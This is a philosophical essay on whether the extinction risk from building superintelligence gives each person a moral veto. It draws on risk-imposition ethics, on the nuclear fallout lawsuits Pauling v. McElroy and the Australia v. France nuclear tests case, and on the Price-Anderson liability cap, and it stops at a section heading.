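# Does the risk of extinction from advanced AI give each person a veto?

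## Why one person's refusal does not usually stop a risky activity

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every cognitive task. A few companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have said that it could cause human extinction. If they are right, almost everyone who faces this risk has had no part in the decision to take it.

Moral philosophers call an act that raises the chance of harm to someone else a risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. Driving and running a chemical plant are both examples. Most ethicists hold that people may impose some risks on others without their permission, because requiring everyone's permission would bring ordinary life to a stop. It is less clear whether the reasons that excuse a driver also excuse a developer of superintelligence who imposes a risk of extinction.

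### A veto and a say

An individual veto is one person's power to make an activity impermissible by refusing the risk it puts on them. This is much stronger than having a say. A majority can outvote a voter, and a council can approve a factory after hearing a resident object. Someone with a veto needs no allies and does not have to persuade anybody. The veto discussed here is moral, so it would make the activity wrong even if no court enforced it, much as breaking a promise is wrong even when nobody can sue.

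People meet vetoes most often in medicine. A patient may refuse an operation that every doctor in the hospital recommends, and the surgeon must then not perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this with democracy. A common defence of democratic government appeals to the wisdom of large numbers of voters, yet in the clinic a single non-expert can overrule many experts. A weaker veto might stand only until stated conditions are met, such as a factory fitting filters to its chimneys.

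If an activity needs the actual consent of everyone it endangers, anyone can stop it by refusing. Nobody has a veto if the activity needs only hypothetical consent, which is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, such as being well informed or not knowing which place in society they will occupy. A woman who objects to a new airport may still count as having hypothetically consented if people under those conditions would have agreed to it.

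### Driving through a town

When one adult in a town of 10,000 drives to work, the trip puts each of the others at a very small risk of death. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, common moral opinion condemns driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accepts it at 1 in 1 billion, since otherwise nobody could drive at all.

If a risky activity required the actual consent of everyone it put at risk, each of them could veto it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that everyone could then block everyone else, creating "a society of stalemates". You could stop anyone from driving in your town, and the driver could stop you from lighting a coal fire, because the smoke adds to the health risks of the people who breathe it. This stalemate problem is the main reason philosophers reject the individual veto as a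 general rule.

In a large population, requiring everyone's consent to an activity in practice prohibits it, because very few objectors are needed to block it. If each of the 10,000 is 99.9 per cent likely to agree to driving, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. *Risk Ethics* applies the point to industries that a society needs but whose emissions bother the neighbours, arguing that a handful of people could keep such plants out by withholding consent, which would leave everyone else worse off.

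A person who stops a risky activity also loses its benefits. Stopping traffic, for example, also stops ambulances and food deliveries. A town without cars or coal fires would still have risks, since people in unheated houses fall ill. Hansson adds that actual consent helps least where every available option carries some risk, because the parties can then object to all of them.

Philosophers who want to keep consent but avoid the stalemate turn to hypothetical consent. They ask which rules about risk people would accept in advance, but different people would accept different rules. John Rawls imagined citizens choosing a social order without knowing how likely they were to end up in any particular position. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. John Harsanyi imagined citizens who knew the odds. If a fifth of the population will be migrant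 workers, each citizen assumes a 20 per cent chance of becoming one, and they all choose the order with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Hansson doubts that anyone has shown how people who follow different rules of this sort could reach agreement. If they agree only because the theorist has given them all the same rule, the rule determines the outcome and their consent adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contains the further objection that real pedestrians know who they are, and their uncertainty about being run over has little in common with ignorance of one's whole place in society.

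The disagreement over which rule people would use to weigh risks would matter a great deal for extinction. Someone who follows maximin would reject almost any avoidable chance of the worst outcome, while someone who maximises expected utility would accept some chance of it for a large enough benefit. So asking what people would have agreed to cannot settle whether developers may take the risk without first settling which rule to use.

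### How slight a chance violates a right

A critic of risky activities can appeal to rights instead of contracts. If you have a right that I not kill you, perhaps you also have a right that I not risk killing you. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pictured rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent. He raised a difficulty for this argument by asking how small a chance of crossing the boundary already violates the person's rights.

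If imposing any risk of harm on someone violated their rights, nobody would be allowed to drive. Nozick therefore considered counting an act as a violation only when its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches some fixed value. But he could not find a suitable value, because in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since the tradition has no minimum for certain harms, there is no obvious way to set one for possible harms. Nozick left room for a theory that draws the line by something other than probability, but he thought nobody had yet produced a satisfactory one.

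Nozick also noticed that whether a risk is allowed depends heavily on how valuable the activity is. Mining and railways may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers, yet a society might permit the mines and trains because it finds them valuable and forbid the game because it does not. This raises the question of who is entitled to judge the value. Nozick was writing about a world without a government, where nobody has the authority to decide for everyone. Developers who judge that superintelligence is worth the danger to the rest of humanity are in a similar position, because no institution represents everyone at risk.

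Later writers have mostly tried one of two solutions. Some say that people have a right against high risks but not low ones. Others say that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that good enough reasons can override it.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), Martin Smith explains why a threshold is hard to defend. Suppose imposing a risk of death violates someone's right only if the risk exceeds 1 in 500,000. A man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000. That is below the threshold, so on this view he has not violated her right. Smith thinks, surely correctly, that a bystander could use force to stop him and that a court could punish him.

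Large groups are also a problem for the threshold. In a case that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can tip it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, at a 1 in 1,000 risk to the neighbour, or into a river with a million people downstream, at a 1 in 1,000,000 risk to each. If the threshold lies between those two figures, dumping in the pond violates the neighbour's right, but dumping in the river violates nobody's, even though it is more than 60 per cent likely to harm somebody. A polluter could therefore avoid violating anyone's rights by spreading the danger across more people. In its survey of the field, Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's separate objection that any such threshold would be vague.

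Each of Smith's cases does little to justify creating a risk of extinction. Either everyone dies or no one does, so each person's chance of dying this way equals the chance of extinction, however many people are exposed. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would be 5,000 times the threshold in the revolver case. Defenders of the threshold can therefore excuse drivers and still condemn a developer who creates such a risk.

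McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Suppose I fall suddenly ill and you own a stock of the drug that would save me, but I have no time to ask you for it. If I take a dose, I infringe your property right but act permissibly. On this view, drivers infringe pedestrians' rights by putting them at risk, but their reasons for driving are good enough to make this permissible.

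Smith replies that this makes rights very weak, because a wish for toast would be enough to override a neighbour's right to life and limb. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills her. McCarthy distinguishes making toast from playing Russian roulette on someone by intention, because the gunman means to impose a risk and the cook does not. Smith answers with the case of a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers him a slice of toast if he will play one low-risk round of Russian roulette on his neighbour. He only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but what he does is hardly better than if he had played for the thrill.

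McCarthy also holds that, at least in some cases, whoever imposes a risk must compensate the person it harms. This requirement brings back some of the paralysis. Nozick considered paying everyone exposed to a risk, but thought that working out each exposure and its price would be enormously expensive. Paying only the people who are harmed is cheaper, but it leaves open whether someone who couldn't afford to pay may take the risk at all. Death is the hardest case because the victim cannot receive the payment.

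Smith's own proposal redefines a high risk as one where the harm would be a normal result of the act, meaning a result that needs no special explanation. If the revolver fires, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making a slice of toast burns down the house next door, there must have been a faulty wire or a gas leak. The proposal also prevents people from justifying a risky act by spreading the risk so that each person's share is small. If the normal results of dumping in the river include harm to somebody, they include harm to some particular person, and that person has a right against the dumping. Applied to superintelligence, the proposal would shift the dispute from the probability of a catastrophe to whether one is a normal result of building such systems with current methods or would require a freak failure.

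In *Risk and Rights* (2012), the German philosopher Klaus Steigleder argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to a risk of serious harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others. A general permission to impose some risks would damage people's well-being too much, while a general prohibition on others would take away too much of their freedom. Letting one person veto a risk of the second kind would wrong the people it stopped. Driving to work fits easily among the protected freedoms, but building superintelligence is harder to include, since very few people need to be free to build it in order to live as they choose.

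### Hansson's exemption from the right

Hansson starts from a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless something overrides it, not to be exposed by others to risks of damage such as injury or loss of property. He gives up looking for a probability at which the right begins. Whoever creates the risk then has to justify it. Hansson calls the question of when the right gives way the exemption problem, and he approaches it by testing a series of rules and revising each where it fails.

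Hansson begins with the rule that a risk is acceptable when a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who gets the benefit. Professional risk analysts work in much this way, and Hansson thinks it treats people badly. A polluting factory in Sweden may be a net gain for the country, while the people next door breathe all of the pollution and receive a small part of the money. In another example, gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Venting means ten expected deaths against 0.9, so under the rule the manager should send the repairman in. Hansson holds that a rational manager could still refuse to do that to one man.

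He has another objection to the arithmetic that bears directly on extinction. Adding up expected gains and losses is a sound policy when a society makes many similar decisions, such as rules about seat belts, because good and bad luck even out over the years, but no later good luck could offset a nuclear war.

Suppose instead that the benefit must go to the person who bears the risk. This rule protects individuals, but it would also stop traffic. Hansson and the strangers who drive in Stockholm gain nothing from each other's driving, so any of them could demand that the others stop. The stalemate therefore returns even though the rule doesn't require consent.

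Hansson proposes letting people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. This is a reciprocal risk, one that people impose on each other in roughly equal measure, and the exchange leaves both of us better off than a ban would. The idea predates Hansson. Nozick credits the legal scholar Charles Fried with suggesting that people would willingly join a pool in which each may impose normal risks of death on the rest. Nozick worried about how the pool would treat children. A child killed by a car has never driven, so has received nothing comparable to the driver's benefit, and the fact that other children will grow up to drive does not make up for this.

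A rule that only lets people trade a risk for the same kind of risk is also too narrow for a modern economy. Suppose a factory near your home makes a product you never use, and its fumes slightly endanger you. A distant factory makes something you do use and endangers the people who live near it, one of whom buys the product made near you. None of you has traded a risk for the same kind of risk, but you all gain from the arrangement. Hansson therefore widens the rule to cover any social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

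That version would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and an upper class lives in safety. If the workers are even slightly better off than they would be outside society, the system works to their advantage. Hansson's final version therefore adds fairness, so that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also draws on his 2013 book, one can further require the system to remove or make up for inequalities that come from disease and disability.

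Hansson's rule does not require the consent of the people exposed to a risk, so it does not give each of them a veto. A resident who hates cars cannot forbid driving if she gets a fair share of the benefits that traffic brings to the town. The rule does entitle each person to a justification that concerns them in particular. In Hansson's illustration, someone who wants to impose a risk on a Ms Smith has to show why she may be exposed to it, and showing that the risk is worthwhile for society is not enough.

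He calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open the important question of who decides whether a system works to someone's advantage. If the exposed person has the final say, she has a veto again. If someone else does, a person who values safety far more than her neighbours do can be overruled about her own good. In traffic, the difference is tolerable because most people agree on whether the system benefits them. There is no reason to expect such agreement about a technology that might kill everyone or might greatly improve their lives.

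A patient's veto does not extend to the people around a factory, partly because the planners of an engineering project, unlike a surgeon, cannot list everyone it will affect. Giving all of them vetoes is unworkable for the same reason as in the town. A more basic problem is that informed consent comes at the end of the process, when the patient accepts or refuses a treatment that somebody else has designed. People who will have to live with a project have an interest in shaping it and in which alternatives are considered.

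Only part of this applies to a universal risk, one that everyone alive is exposed to and no one can opt out of. The people affected by such a risk are easy to identify. But a refusal alone does not settle which safeguards would make the risk acceptable or who would design them, and in that respect a veto gives people less than a share in the decision would.

### The argument for a veto

The usual case against an individual veto is that giving one to everyone would bring stalemate, that the risks of daily life are mostly reciprocal and the people who bear them share in the benefits, and that whoever causes harm can often pay compensation. Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, makes compensation central to any compromise because forbidding highly beneficial activities outright would sacrifice too much to be defensible. Another objection is that a veto would encourage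 holdouts, people who do not mind the risk but refuse until somebody pays them to agree.

All of these reasons apply to driving. The argument for a veto over superintelligence is that none of them applies when a few people impose a risk on everyone, the others impose no comparable risk on them, and nobody could compensate for the harm.

1. Each person has a prima facie right that others not expose them to a risk of death.
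2. Others may override that right without the person's agreement only if a refusal would bring ordinary life to a stalemate, or the risk is reciprocal, or the person receives a fair share of benefits that outweigh the risk, or those who impose the risk can compensate for the harm.
3. A few developers, by building superintelligence, would expose everyone alive to a risk of extinction.
4. If those developers stopped, people could go on driving, heating their homes and running their factories, so no stalemate would follow.
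5. The rest of humanity imposes no comparable risk on the developers.
6. Extinction is a non-compensable harm, meaning that no later payment could make the victims whole.
7. The benefits that developers hope for do not yet give each person a fair share in a system that works to their advantage.
8. Nothing therefore overrides the right, and only the person who holds it can waive it.
9. So any one person's refusal makes building superintelligence impermissible.

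The risk is not reciprocal just because the developers would die too, since they have chosen it for themselves and everyone else, and nobody has chosen a risk for them. A stricter principle in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* supports the step about compensation. On this principle, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that nobody could realistically repair.

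The seventh step is much easier to attack. If superintelligence would cure diseases that now kill people, it might save the same person it puts at risk, and a developer who guaranteed everyone access could claim to meet Hansson's test. The second step is also open to challenge. Its list may be incomplete, since it omits the interests of people who want the technology and would suffer without it. The argument also doesn't deal with holdouts. Among eight billion people, someone is certain to refuse, whether from fear, principle or the hope of payment, and the ninth step gives all these refusals the same force.

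## Fallout from nuclear tests: risks that run one way

The argument for a veto over superintelligence depends partly on the risk running one way, from a few developers to everyone else. Atmospheric nuclear tests also imposed a one-way risk. Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China exploded 504 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, with the combined force of 440 million tons of TNT. Radioactive debris also fell on other countries, which had tested nothing in the atmosphere.

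Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, writing in American Scientist (2006), explain how fallout spread around the world. A nuclear explosion vaporises everything inside its fireball, which rises and carries the debris up. Large particles come down fairly near the site, while small ones can travel around the world. The biggest explosions pushed material into the stratosphere, where it could stay for years before settling fairly evenly over the globe. By then the short-lived substances had mostly decayed, but most of the strontium-90 and caesium-137 remained, because each takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. By the early 1960s scientists could find traces of the tests in soil and water everywhere, and even in polar ice.

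People near the test sites received the heaviest doses. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under an agreement with the United Nations. The explosion was larger than expected, and the wind carried the cloud over inhabited atolls. Within about six hours an ash-like powder was falling on the people of Rongelap and settling on their food and cooking pots. The article in American Scientist estimates that fallout will cause 219 thyroid cancers among the roughly 14,000 people of the less exposed islands, on top of the 126 that would have occurred anyway.

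Far from the test sites, each person's dose was small, so the deaths can only be estimated statistically. In *Is it Safe?*, a study published by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, Casey-Maslen and Østern (2025) put the eventual toll of atmospheric testing at two million or more cancer deaths worldwide, a quarter of which have already occurred. They expect a similar number of deaths from heart and circulatory disease.

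These totals are uncertain. Simon and his colleagues expect external radiation from fallout to cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal. The same death rate across the world population of the 1950s would mean somewhat under 200,000 deaths. That figure leaves out radiation from contaminated food and anyone born later.

Even on the higher estimate, an average test would account for about 4,000 cancer deaths. Spread equally over the three billion people alive in 1960, that is a risk of about 1 in 750,000 per person. This is below the threshold of 1 in 500,000 in Smith's revolver example, so on that view the average test would not have violated the rights of anyone far from the site, although it killed thousands of people. McCarthy's case of the polluted river has the same structure.

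The two superpowers did exchange risks to some extent, since fallout from each one's tests landed on the other. The Marshall Islanders were exposed to fallout from others' tests but conducted none of their own.

### Pauling and the Marshall Islanders go to court

In April 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling and others asked a federal court in Washington to stop the American tests. The 39 people who later appealed included 16 Marshall Islanders, eight Americans and seven Japanese. They argued that fallout would injure them, the rest of the world's population and future generations. The islanders added that the bombs threatened to destroy or contaminate their food supply. If the court had granted an injunction, the refusal of a few dozen people would have stopped every American test.

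In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1958), the United States District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against the plaintiffs. The judge found that they had not clearly shown that the current tests would do serious harm, or that the possible harm outweighed the public interest in national defence. He also held that foreigners living abroad could not rely on the American Constitution, and that the UN Charter and the agreement governing the islands gave individuals no rights enforceable in his court. Only governments could complain of a breach, through diplomacy. This was little use to the Marshall Islanders, because the government responsible for them was testing the bombs. The UN's Trusteeship Council had already rejected a similar complaint from them in 1956.

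In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the appeal judges of the D.C. Circuit agreed that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake someone needs before a court will hear their case. The judges described them as protesting "on behalf of all mankind" about a risk they shared "in common with people generally". They said none of the plaintiffs had alleged a specific injury apart from everyone else's, even though the islanders had complained about their own food.

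This rule makes a universal risk the hardest kind to challenge in court, because the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to claim a special injury. But the rule determines only who may sue, and the tests could have wronged each person even if they wronged everybody in the same way. There is a reasonable case for leaving widely shared grievances to elected politicians, but the Marshall Islanders had no vote in American elections.

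One of the three judges, David Bazelon, partly dissented. The United States had suspended testing in October 1958, and he agreed that the danger was now too remote for an injunction, but he would have left the plaintiffs free to sue again if the tests resumed. They did resume, and in the spring and early summer of 1962 the United States carried out more than 20 tests at Christmas Island in the Pacific.

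In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Public concern about fallout helped end atmospheric testing, but the treaty gave the people exposed to fallout no power to enforce the ban. It also allowed underground tests, and any party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its "supreme interests". France and China did not sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere after the ban, China as late as 1980.

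### Australia refuses French fallout

France began testing nuclear weapons at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland, in 1966. In May 1973 Australia took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states. Australia argued that dropping fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people "shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources". If this was right, Australia did not have to prove that the fallout had hurt anyone. It was close to claiming a veto, though one held by a country instead of a person.

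France refused to appear, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction, partly because France had excluded disputes about national defence. It had pointed out in an earlier diplomatic note that Australia's own radiation committee had found no danger to health. France argued that without proven damage it had broken no rule, and said it could not see what legal limit on fallout Australia was relying on. The two governments were now disputing Nozick's question of how small a risk can violate a person's rights.

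In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order. Until the final judgment, France was to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia. The judges reasoned that the evidence did not rule out Australia later proving that the fallout caused irreparable damage, though they did not find that it was harmful. On paper, the order gave Australia something like a weaker veto, since its refusal would stand until the court had ruled. Judge Louis Ignacio-Pinto, who voted against the order, objected that France had sovereignty over its territory too, and doubted that Australia's will alone could take away France's right to test there.

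France ignored the order and carried out more atmospheric tests in the summers of 1973 and 1974. During 1974, its president and ministers announced that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last, because French technology had advanced far enough to test underground. In December, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that these public statements legally bound France. The judges concluded by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer has any object" and closed the case.

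The court therefore never decided whether it had jurisdiction, whether the tests had been unlawful, or whether a country needs its neighbours' consent before it drops fallout on them. Australia got the result it wanted, but France had chosen when to end the tests and had not accepted that Australia's refusal obliged it to stop.

### What the victims of a one-way risk can claim

Even if Australia had proved that the risk ran only one way, it might not have been entitled to stop the tests. In his influential *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that people have a right to compensation when they are injured by a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater in degree than the risks they impose in return and different in kind. Two aircraft flying near each other create a reciprocal risk of collision, but an aircraft flying over a house creates a non-reciprocal risk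 because the people inside do nothing to endanger the pilot.

Fletcher used this idea to explain an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a landowner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself. Fletcher thought the result would have been different if the landowner had built the reservoir in a textile district full of dams and mills, because the neighbours would have been imposing similar risks on each other.

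The principle of fairness behind these cases is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. It applies easily to the Marshall Islanders but less easily to Australia, which had helped Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil in the 1950s and so had contributed some fallout itself. Fletcher admits there is no precise way to decide when two risks offset each other. He asks, for example, whether the risk from driving a car is of the same kind as the risk from riding a bicycle.

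But the right Fletcher describes gives victims compensation in place of the security they have lost, not a veto over the activity. A homeowner can claim for the damage if an aircraft crashes into the roof, but cannot ground the airline. Fletcher argues that society may need some people to bear more risk than others, so he wanted the law to protect individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting" activities that benefit the community.

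So a one-way risk does not by itself establish a veto. Someone who wants to forbid it also has to show that the activity does not serve the community well enough, or that payment cannot replace the security people have lost. Fallout gives some support to the second claim, because nobody can identify the 22,000 people whose cancer came from the tests. Americans alive in 1952 could expect about 60 million cancers anyway.

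Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, doubts that the direction of a risk should decide even who owes compensation. He finds no convincing moral reason for Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and how the activity's benefits are distributed.

If Slavny is right, the argument for a veto over superintelligence should rely less on the fact that other people impose no comparable risk on developers, and more on the fact that they cannot avoid the risk and may receive little in return. The Marshall Islanders could not avoid the fallout. It is harder to say whether they and others benefited from the tests.

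### Did deterrence repay the people exposed?

The governments that tested nuclear weapons could reply that the weapons deterred war and so protected many of the people exposed to the fallout. Australia had once accepted this argument. In 1962 its external affairs minister said that the United States must be free to test in the atmosphere if it judged this necessary "for the security of the free world". André Gros, a French judge who voted to close the case in 1974, thought that Australia could not condemn French tests after approving those of its allies.

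His objection is strong against the Australian government but much weaker against people who never agreed to any tests. The benefits were also spread differently from the fallout. America's allies could expect it to defend them, while people in countries outside both alliances received fallout without any such promise.

People exposed to fallout from the tests would still have gained if deterrence prevented a third world war, since fallout from a nuclear war would also have reached them. That benefit could have been far larger than the harm from testing. But nobody can show that the tests made war less likely, and the governments that judged they did were the ones that wanted the weapons. Even if those governments were right, Hansson would also ask whether the system was equitable, and it is hard to see how it was equitable for the people of Rongelap.

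Deterrence also required working weapons, but not necessarily explosions in the open air. According to Casey-Maslen and Østern, about three quarters of the world's 2,069 nuclear tests took place underground. Underground tests can leak radioactive gas and contaminate groundwater, but they usually do less damage than atmospheric ones. The French statements of 1974 suggest that a country may have needed some atmospheric tests before it could move underground. Once it could test underground, deterrence no longer gave it a good reason to spread fallout over other people.

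A government might say instead that its rivals left it no choice. Fletcher discusses a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, endangering pedestrians nearby. The threat excused the driver, but in Fletcher's view such an excuse does not cancel the right of the people he put at risk. Governments also had much more time to think than the driver. The American tests of 1958 had been public knowledge since September 1957.

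Rivalry is a reason not to stop alone, and Pauling and his fellow plaintiffs allowed for it in a second lawsuit. As an alternative to an outright ban, they asked for an injunction that would take effect only if the Soviet Union's supreme court issued a matching one, so that neither superpower would fall behind by obeying. The American courts rejected this suit too, in 1964, but by then the test ban treaty had imposed the same kind of mutual restraint on atmospheric tests. A developer who says that a rival would build superintelligence anyway is likewise giving a reason not to stop alone, which doesn't settle whether all developers should stop together.

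## Nuclear power and its liability cap: harms that cannot be compensated

Fletcher's compromise lets a useful but dangerous activity continue if those who run it compensate the people it injures. Nuclear power is a hard case because the companies that wanted to build reactors could not have paid for the worst possible accident.

The United States first allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but few would risk it without protection from lawsuits. A vice-president of General Electric told Congress that he would recommend halting work on the Dresden nuclear power station unless it passed a suitable law. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the victims of any one reactor accident to a combined $560 million. Insurance would cover the first $60 million and the government the rest. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to $105 million, but the cap was still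 $560 million.

The companies got this law because they could refuse to take part, while people who live beside a reactor have no comparable way to refuse. In 1975, when the Act was due for renewal, a small firm that believed it was the only source of certain reactor parts said it would probably stop bidding for the work if the cap lapsed. Lenders still have this power. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, Japanese fears of liability for an American meltdown have held up a plan to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama.

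### The neighbours of two power stations go to court

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 local residents sued over two nuclear power stations that the Duke Power Company was building near Charlotte, North Carolina. About one and a half million people lived within 50 miles of each station. The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the liability cap unconstitutional. They did not ask it to stop construction, but the trial judge found that Duke probably could not finish the plants without the cap. A right to full compensation would therefore have worked much like a veto, because nobody could afford to pay that compensation.

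The two sides disagreed about the danger. A government study put the chance that a reactor's core would overheat and melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave odds of one in a billion for an accident that would kill 3,300 people quickly and do $14 billion of property damage, 25 times the cap. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified for the residents, thought there was as much as a 4 per cent chance that one of Duke's four new reactors would melt down during its working life.

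In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977, Environmental Law Reporter), Judge McMillan declined to choose between these figures, because the danger was real on either side's odds. He struck down the cap because it bore no relation to the losses an accident might cause, and because it made whoever happened to live downwind bear those losses for the benefit of the whole country. Duke's side pointed out that the law also limited what airlines owed their passengers. McMillan answered that a passenger can stay at home, while a reactor's neighbour "has no option at all". Nor would any company sell the neighbours insurance against radiation.

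The Supreme Court reversed McMillan's decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which the residents could overturn only by showing that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He thought Congress had good reason to attract private investment. He considered an accident with damages above the cap extremely unlikely, and noted that Congress had promised to take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" if one happened. He also rejected McMillan's finding that the cap encouraged carelessness, since the licensing rules still applied and an accident could bankrupt the utility.

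Burger also held that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for the right to sue. They had a guaranteed fund and did not have to prove fault, whereas without the Act they would have a claim against a company that might soon run out of money. McMillan had thought the no-fault rule nearly worthless, because under *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the reservoir case, a company handling something so dangerous would probably be liable without fault anyway.

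A guaranteed fund is better than a claim against a bankrupt utility, but that comparison applies only if the plant would exist without the Act. When the Supreme Court decided that the residents could sue, it accepted that the plants would probably not operate without the Act. The Act therefore exposed the residents to a danger they probably would not otherwise have faced, with only an incomplete promise of compensation.

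The cap has since grown to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), under a system that Congress has extended to 2065. Each site carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $166 million per reactor, but no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so full payment could take nearly seven years. The insurance has been enough so far. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Fukushima accident in 2011 has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. For an American accident that also involved three reactors, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay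 the rest.

### Nozick on payment and fear

Raising the cap would not settle whether full payment justifies a risk that people have refused. Nozick asked why anyone should need permission to cross another person's boundary if they pay for the damage afterwards. He defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Asking first is sometimes impossible. A driver, for example, cannot know which pedestrian he will hit. Nozick thought this was a reason to permit some acts, but not all, as long as the victims are compensated.

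One problem with letting a company impose a risk first and compensate later is who keeps the profit. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by exposing a neighbour to some risk, and the neighbour would accept it for as little as $1 million. If the company needs the neighbour's consent, the neighbour can bargain for a larger share of the gain. If it can act first and compensate later, it owes only $1 million and keeps the other $9 million.

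The other problem Nozick raises is fear. You would have little reason to dread theft if you knew the thief would repay you in full, but you would still dread having your arm broken, even with payment guaranteed. If the law let people break arms for a fee, everyone would be anxious, including the many who were never attacked, and no assailant would owe them anything. So a community may forbid acts that people fear even when they expect compensation.

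The fear around Charlotte fits this argument. Duke Power blamed "scare stories" for its suppliers' reluctance, but McMillan found the fear "objectively reasonable", and some residents had already moved away. If no accident happened, the fund would pay residents nothing for years of worry. The Supreme Court left open whether such fear counts as a legal injury. Fear is a poor measure of how wrong a risk is, though, because people can be unaware of a real danger or frightened by a false rumour.

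Death raises a different difficulty because, as Nozick observed, a rule that permits injuries only if they are compensated would in effect forbid any injury that nobody could compensate. Forbidding killing is plausible, but forbidding small risks of killing is much less so, since every car journey carries such a risk. The argument from fear also does not forbid a risk too slight to frighten anyone.

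### McCarthy's debt for the risk itself

McCarthy deals with this by holding that I owe you for the risk itself. If I expose you to a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, I have made your prospects worse by $10, whether or not you lose anything. I can settle the debt by paying you $10 now, or I can guarantee you $100 if the loss happens, so that you are no worse off whether or not it does.

McCarthy usually prefers the guarantee because Nozick's worry about the expense of paying everyone exposed to the risk applies here too. Under the guarantee, only the injured collect money in practice, as they do now.

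A guarantee doesn't work for death, so McCarthy needs the immediate payment in that case. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss his example of a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits until she is dying, no award will make up for her death. But she might have agreed beforehand to so small a risk for a fee, and the scientists can pay her that fee now, whether or not she ever falls ill.

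The legal philosophers Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein argue that closely related theories are incompatible with central features of negligence law. The obvious conflict is that courts award damages for injuries but hardly ever for near misses. McCarthy can answer that people who escape injury have already benefited from the guarantee.

It is harder to say who has imposed a risk on whom. A hang-glider landing in an empty field endangers nobody, but if someone walks across the field, each could say the other created the danger. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that the theory could follow negligence law and attribute the extra risk to whoever was careless. That would weaken the case of the residents near Charlotte, because a carefully run reactor would then count as imposing no risk on them.

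Paying people immediately for a risk also requires agreement on its probability. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the government's reactor study might have understated the risk by a factor of up to several hundred. If Duke had tried to pay its neighbours for the risk itself, the amount owed could have varied by the same factor, depending on which estimate was used.

### Four ways compensation can fail

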